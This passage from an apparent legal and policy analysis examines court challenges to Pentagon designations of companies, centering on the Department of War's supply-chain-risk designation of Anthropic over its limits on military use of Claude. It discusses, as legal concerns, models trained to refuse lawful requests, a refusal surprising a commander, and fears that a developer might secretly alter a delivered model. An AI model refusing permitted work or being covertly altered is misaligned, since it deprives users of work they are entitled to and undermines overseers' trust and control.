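The standard of review that judges state does not predict the result either. Contreras spoke of "heightened deference" and ruled for Xiaomi, and Boasberg called review "extremely deferential" and ruled for WuXi AppTec. Friedman also deferred, but upheld the listings of Hesai and DJI. Judges seem to defer to the government's forecasts and technical judgments, but not to its account of what a document contains.

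This division is sensible, but a company can rarely disprove a prediction about its future behavior, while it can disprove a false statement about who owns its shares. An official who wants a designation to survive in court may therefore do better with a plausible forecast than with a specific accusation, even though the accusation would tell the public more.

### Minimum rationality or better paperwork

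On one reading of the record, courts hold the government to a minimum standard of rationality even when it invokes national security. In *The Orwell Card*, a commentary on the March injunction in San Francisco, Lee (2026) praised Judge Lin for refusing to treat national security as "a conversation-stopper". Lin had quoted the Supreme Court's statement that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec rulings support this reading, since both judges deferred to the Pentagon but still found its evidence inadequate.

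On a skeptical reading, judges correct only careless paperwork, which the government can redo. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon removed the company "without prejudice to relisting". Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the White House budget office could still restrict WuXi AppTec through a second route in the BIOSECURE Act that does not depend on the Pentagon's list. That route covers biotechnology companies that a foreign adversary's government directs and that threaten American security.

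The government's actions after its defeats are a fair test of these readings. It quickly wrote a better case against Hesai, and it has revived grounds against DJI that Friedman rejected. It has not relisted Xiaomi or Luokung, although the 2021 law is broader than the one used against them and the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list in June 2026 alone. Trade diplomacy might explain some of this restraint. Still, the Pentagon has had more than five years to fix any careless drafting, which suggests that drafting was not the only problem in 2021.

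The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but the minimum the government must meet is low. It protects a company when officials have no accurate, relevant facts to cite against it, but does much less for one with an office in an industrial park that counts against it. Issuing a new list also may not end a suit over an old one. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit let DJI's challenge to an older listing continue, partly because each annual listing might separately damage the company's reputation. Winning that challenge would not remove DJI from the new list.

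### How little a few cases can prove

The companies most likely to sue over a designation have a large American business, money for lawyers and a good case, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many other listings would survive a challenge. Mondaq (2026) counted 188 entities on the June list and one new lawsuit by June 9, the day after the Pentagon posted the list. WuXi AppTec sued two days later, and others may follow, but many listed companies have little reason to. A state-owned shipbuilder with few American customers, for example, would gain almost nothing from winning.

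The rulings are also less independent than they look. Contreras decided both 2021 cases, Friedman decided Hesai's and DJI's, and Garcia wrote both appeals opinions. In June 2026, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) accurately reported that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of the new list under the APA, but that success rested mainly on Friedman's two rulings. Within ten weeks, Boasberg had blocked WuXi AppTec's listing and the D.C. Circuit had sent both of Friedman's cases back.

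Settlements and unfiled challenges also leave fewer rulings to compare. Xiaomi's case ended before a final judgment, AMEC's ended before any ruling, and Kaspersky apparently never challenged the 2024 sales ban. A company that gives up may have had a hopeless case, or it may have lost too many customers to continue.

Comparisons between cases involving the same company are the most informative, because the company and much of the evidence stay the same. TikTok's results changed after Congress replaced emergency powers with a statute, and Anthropic's differed between its Section 3252 and Section 4713 cases. Both the law and the judges differed within each pair, and two pairs are too few to determine how much each affected the results.

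## What the record means for AI developers that restrict military use

An AI developer that limits how the military may use its model can lose a contract, lose other customers, or face a government threat to force it to supply the model anyway. No judge has had to rule on that threat. Courts have allowed some of the other pressure and blocked some of it, but even a developer with a good case has to stay in business until the court rules.

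### Declining to buy

The Department of War can stop buying a model because it dislikes the developer's terms. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government can generally choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. Judge Lin cited that case while ruling for Anthropic. Her March injunction also left the Department free to move to other AI companies, as the law firm Fluet (2026) told defense contractors.

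The Department may not end a contract purely to punish criticism. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said that his county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although judges must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. A developer that loses a contract because it refused a term does not have this retaliation claim.

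The Department puts little pressure on a large developer by refusing to buy its products. Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its reported revenue for 2026 is about $33 billion. A small company that sells mainly to the military would have much more to lose.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, news reports in April said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The White House budget office was preparing procedures for other agencies to use it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one part of the Department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest removed Claude. Anthropic also helped national security customers secure their software at no charge.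 In September the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a military intelligence system from Palantir.

### "Any lawful use" terms

Hegseth's January 2026 order to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under such a clause, the military must still obey the law, but the supplier can't add limits of its own, and government lawyers decide first what the law allows.

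The Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. That argument is good where a statute forbids the conduct, but weaker where only a policy does. For example, Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Department can rewrite its own policy, but it needs a supplier's consent to change their contract.

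On surveillance, Amodei objected that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial brokers, for example, and a model could combine many such purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people. Each purchase might be lawful even though Congress never voted on the system as a whole.

Neither court that ruled on Anthropic struck down the clause, and the company had not asked them to. The judges in Washington accepted that the Department could treat it as essential. In their April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. A developer should therefore assume that the Department may demand the clause in a new contract and refuse to sign without it.

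The courts have not decided whether officials can force the clause into an existing contract before it expires, or what the clause requires when a model refuses a lawful request. A developer that permits every lawful use has not necessarily promised that its model will carry out every lawful instruction, and a dispute over that difference seems likely.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Two of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to the Department's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer. OpenAI announced its deal as the Department was breaking with Anthropic. In the internal note that later leaked, Amodei described the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a competitor, so his opinion of the safeguard should carry less weight.

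If the Department accepted a technical safety layer from OpenAI, it did not object to safeguards as such. It disagreed with Anthropic about who decides which uses to rule out. But the D.C. Circuit's definition of a supply chain risk does not depend on whether the supplier cooperates. A developer that controls a safety layer also controls how its product works, so OpenAI's arrangement might meet the definition too. OpenAI is protected because the Department does not want to use the law against it.

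These agreements also bear on whether the Department needed to exclude Anthropic. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. An agency with that many alternatives can easily replace one supplier, which makes it harder to explain why ending the contract would not have been enough.

### Exclusion as a supply chain risk

Judge Lin held that a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not a risk under Section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the Department to exclude Anthropic for much the same conduct under Section 4713. The Department has little reason to return to Section 3252 while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands.

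TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed jointly by four technology associations, noted that Section 4713 covers products with "embedded or incidental" information technology. The regulations extend an exclusion to anything a contractor uses in performing the contract. On that reading, a firm that writes software for the Army with Claude's help might have to change its tools even if the finished software contains no AI. Some companies did not know whether they would have to rebuild products already made with Claude's help.

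The 2018 law that contains Section 4713 also provides a broader power, which the Department did not use against Anthropic. The Secretaries of War and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can each order agencies to stop buying a product and to remove existing copies. They must first get a recommendation from an interagency council, consider a list of security factors and give the company 30 days' notice. Homeland Security's orders cover civilian agencies and use the same definition of supply chain risk, so officials could try to extend the reasoning in Anthropic's case to those agencies. The extra procedure would give a developer more grounds to challenge an order than Anthropic had.

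### Pressure on contractors and other agencies

Lin barred the government from enforcing Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She relied partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which New York's financial regulator allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the NRA. The Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

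This pressure took effect long before any judge could examine it. On March 2, three days after Hegseth's post, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that his ban appeared to exceed the statute. They still advised contractors to review their use of Anthropic's technology in products for the government and prepare alternatives, because the Department could enforce the ban informally. The advice was sensible because replacing one AI model is a small loss for a contractor compared with the risk of losing the military as a customer.

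Civilian agencies moved even faster. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paused any work it was funding that used Claude.

Informal pressure is harder to stop with an injunction than a formal designation is. After the March ruling, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was partly right, since the other designation was still in force. The Washington Examiner later quoted him describing Anthropic as a risk "for the Defense Industrial Base". Section 4713 lets the Department control what contractors use in its own work, but a cautious company might read that phrase as a warning about all its business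 with Anthropic. If the Department then quietly declined to renew a contract, the company would struggle to prove why.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened on February 24 to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so neither court had to rule on it. Mortlock and colleagues thought the Act could, in theory, have compelled the company to supply Claude on the government's terms, and saw the supply chain designation as a step back from that threat.

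The Act's reach depends on what the government orders. An order for priority access to the existing military version of Claude would resemble an ordinary order for steel or engines. An order to supply Claude without its usage policy would be easier to contest. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue its usage policy is one of those terms, because every customer accepts some version of it. The government could reply that the phrase refers to matters such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for the military.

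The most far-reaching order would require Anthropic to train a new model with fewer refusals. The regulations also allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic doesn't supply such a model. Anthropic could add a free speech claim. TechNet and the other associations argued that the Department was already "compelling the company to alter its expressive product". Courts have not settled whether training a model is expression, and a judge might treat the order as product regulation.

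A company that obeys such an order may also have to pay any legal claims that result. During the Vietnam War the government used the Act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide that veterans later blamed for illnesses. The manufacturers settled the veterans' claims and asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court refused, holding that the Act gives a company a defense against liability but does not make the government pay its losses.

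Trump also threatened to go beyond any particular statute, warning Anthropic to help during the phase-out or face the "Full Power of the Presidency" and "major civil and criminal consequences". In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An order to an AI developer without a statutory basis would face the same objection.

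The threat also has a practical weakness, because the government could compel Anthropic to hand over a model but would need willing engineers to build a better one. Officials said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude, and they would have more reason to fear this if the company were working under compulsion.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and live safeguards

A developer can limit the use of its model by contract, by training the model to refuse, or by running software that checks requests as they arrive and can block them. Claude Gov's contract terms covered the two disputed uses, and the model was trained to refuse some other work, but it had no software that could block requests as they arrived.

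Contract terms are the weakest way to stop a determined customer. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, so the restrictions could hardly have caused a failure in battle. Stating them openly helped the company in court in San Francisco but not in Washington.

Trained refusals come closer to what the Department feared, because they remain in the model after delivery. Lin thought the Department could find them by testing, but the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's training methods as evidence against the company. Other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters to them too.

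The rulings create opposite incentives about disclosure. Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, a developer is safest if it lists its model's refusals in writing and invites the Department to test for them, since a hidden refusal would look much more like sabotage, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the same list could help the Department show that the product is a risk. A developer should probably disclose anyway, because a refusal that surprised a commander would be dangerous and would fail under both rulings.

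Live safeguards carry the most legal risk when the developer operates them. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and Anthropic would have lost that defense if it had run a filter from its own servers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's main worry, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Claude Gov mostly avoids this problem because its monitor cannot intervene, but this also means the monitor cannot enforce limits. In general, limits that work better against an unwilling customer leave the developer in a weaker position in court.

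### When yielding is cheaper than suing

The first injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's February 27 post, the San Francisco judgment after 181 days, and the appeals ruling in Washington after 210. Such delays can affect a developer's choice about whether to restrict military use.

Suppose a restriction costs a company $5 million a day until a court lifts it, and the company cannot recover the money. It keeps its limits on the model if it wins and accepts the government's terms if it loses. Suing is better than accepting those terms at the start only if the value of the limits, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the losses while the company waits for a ruling. That value covers everything the company would avoid by keeping the limits, including staff resignations and the harm it expects the disputed uses to cause.

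The table gives the value at which suing and yielding cost the same. The daily loss and the chances of winning are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Time to ruling | Losses while waiting | Break-even value, 75% chance of winning | Break-even value, 50% chance | Break-even value, 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 days | $135 million | $180 million | $270 million | $540 million |
| 181 days | $905 million | $1.21 billion | $1.81 billion | $3.62 billion |
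| 210 days | $1.05 billion | $1.40 billion | $2.10 billion | $4.20 billion |

A company with an even chance of winning that values its limits on military use at $1 billion should sue if it expects an injunction within a month. If it expects to wait half a year, yielding would cost less. An early injunction therefore matters more to most companies than the final judgment. Lin suspended her injunction for a week, which would have cost this hypothetical company another $35 million.

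The government can also lower a company's chances by using more than one power at once. If a developer must win two cases with independent outcomes and has a 50 percent chance in each, it has a 25 percent chance of winning both. Anthropic needed to win two cases to remove both designations, and it won one.

Anthropic's estimate of its losses was higher than the figure in the table. It told Lin that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Department by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion over the rest of the year, the loss would be about $10 million a day. In September the company said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters.

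Anthropic could afford to fight even if it was losing $10 million a day. At that rate, the 34 days before the injunction took effect would have cost about $340 million, or 1 percent of its reported 2026 revenue, and all 210 days without an injunction about $2.1 billion, or 6 percent. It has also sold shares to the public since the dispute began, and investors valued it at more than $1.5 trillion in November. This does not show that its estimate of its losses was wrong, because the injunction blocked the widest measures and nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute.

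A smaller developer might run out of cash during a 210-day wait for a ruling, even if it had a strong case. If a company with $200 million in annual revenue got 60 percent of it from the military and its contractors, losing all of that business would cost it about $330,000 a day, or $69 million over the 210 days. That is more than a third of a year's revenue.

The calculation leaves out some factors that would change the answer. The government may withdraw its offer once a company sues, which makes losing worse. It may also demand more from a company that yields, which makes the limits more valuable than they first appear. And a win protects every developer, but only the company that sues pays for the case, so fewer companies will sue than the industry as a whole would want.

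### Who should set the limits

One view is that an elected government must control its military tools. The America First Policy Institute objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can remove a President and Congress can cut off his funding, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted part of this view in February, when he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Canadian Lawyer reported.

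The argument is strong when applied to how the military uses tools it owns. It does not justify the government requiring a company to make a particular tool, or punishing one that declines. The Department already controls its operations if it can buy from another company, and OpenAI and xAI were willing to sell. The argument would be stronger if only one company could supply a model the military needed, but then the natural remedy would be the Defense Production Act rather than a finding that the product is dangerous. The Act at least requires the government to say that it needs the product.

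Developers answer that they may refuse uses they consider unsafe and that they know best how their models fail. In an email on January 15, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the Department's expertise in running operations. Sellers of commercial software also routinely set conditions on its use. TechNet and the other associations warned in their brief that technology companies would reconsider selling to the government if a dispute over commercial terms could end in a designation. Schruers, whose trade association joined the brief, said the September ruling "should alarm any government contractor", according to CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

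The case for developer restrictions is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude's maker has expertise in whether the model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, which is partly an engineering question. But whether the government should analyze Americans' data on a large scale is a political question, and knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority to answer it. If the few companies able to build the best models all refused the same lawful use, they would in effect set defense policy without a vote. That has not happened, since other developers accepted the Department's terms, but the objection would be stronger if there were fewer developers.

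The remaining position is that Congress should set the limits. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration, so a careful developer would not lose business to a less careful one. It would also relieve companies of a role that many people think they should not have. Fluet, citing the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, makes the related point that regulating by contract has limits, because officials who use purchasing powers to settle policy disputes are using laws that Congress wrote for other problems.

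Congress may not act, however, and a President who wants unrestricted use can veto a limit that lacks two-thirds support in both houses. Congress's oversight of the Anthropic designation was not encouraging, since it did not ask for more information when Hegseth's letters left out the required discussion of alternatives. Until Congress legislates, leaving the question to it has the same effect as accepting "any lawful use", because everything it has not forbidden remains lawful.

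A narrower change is more likely to pass than a full code for military AI. Congress could amend Section 4713 in a few words to cover only hidden or malicious interference. The Department could still reject any supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Congress would not have to decide whether Anthropic was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lawmakers who think the company was wrong might still support the change, because a later administration could use the current definition against a supplier they favor.
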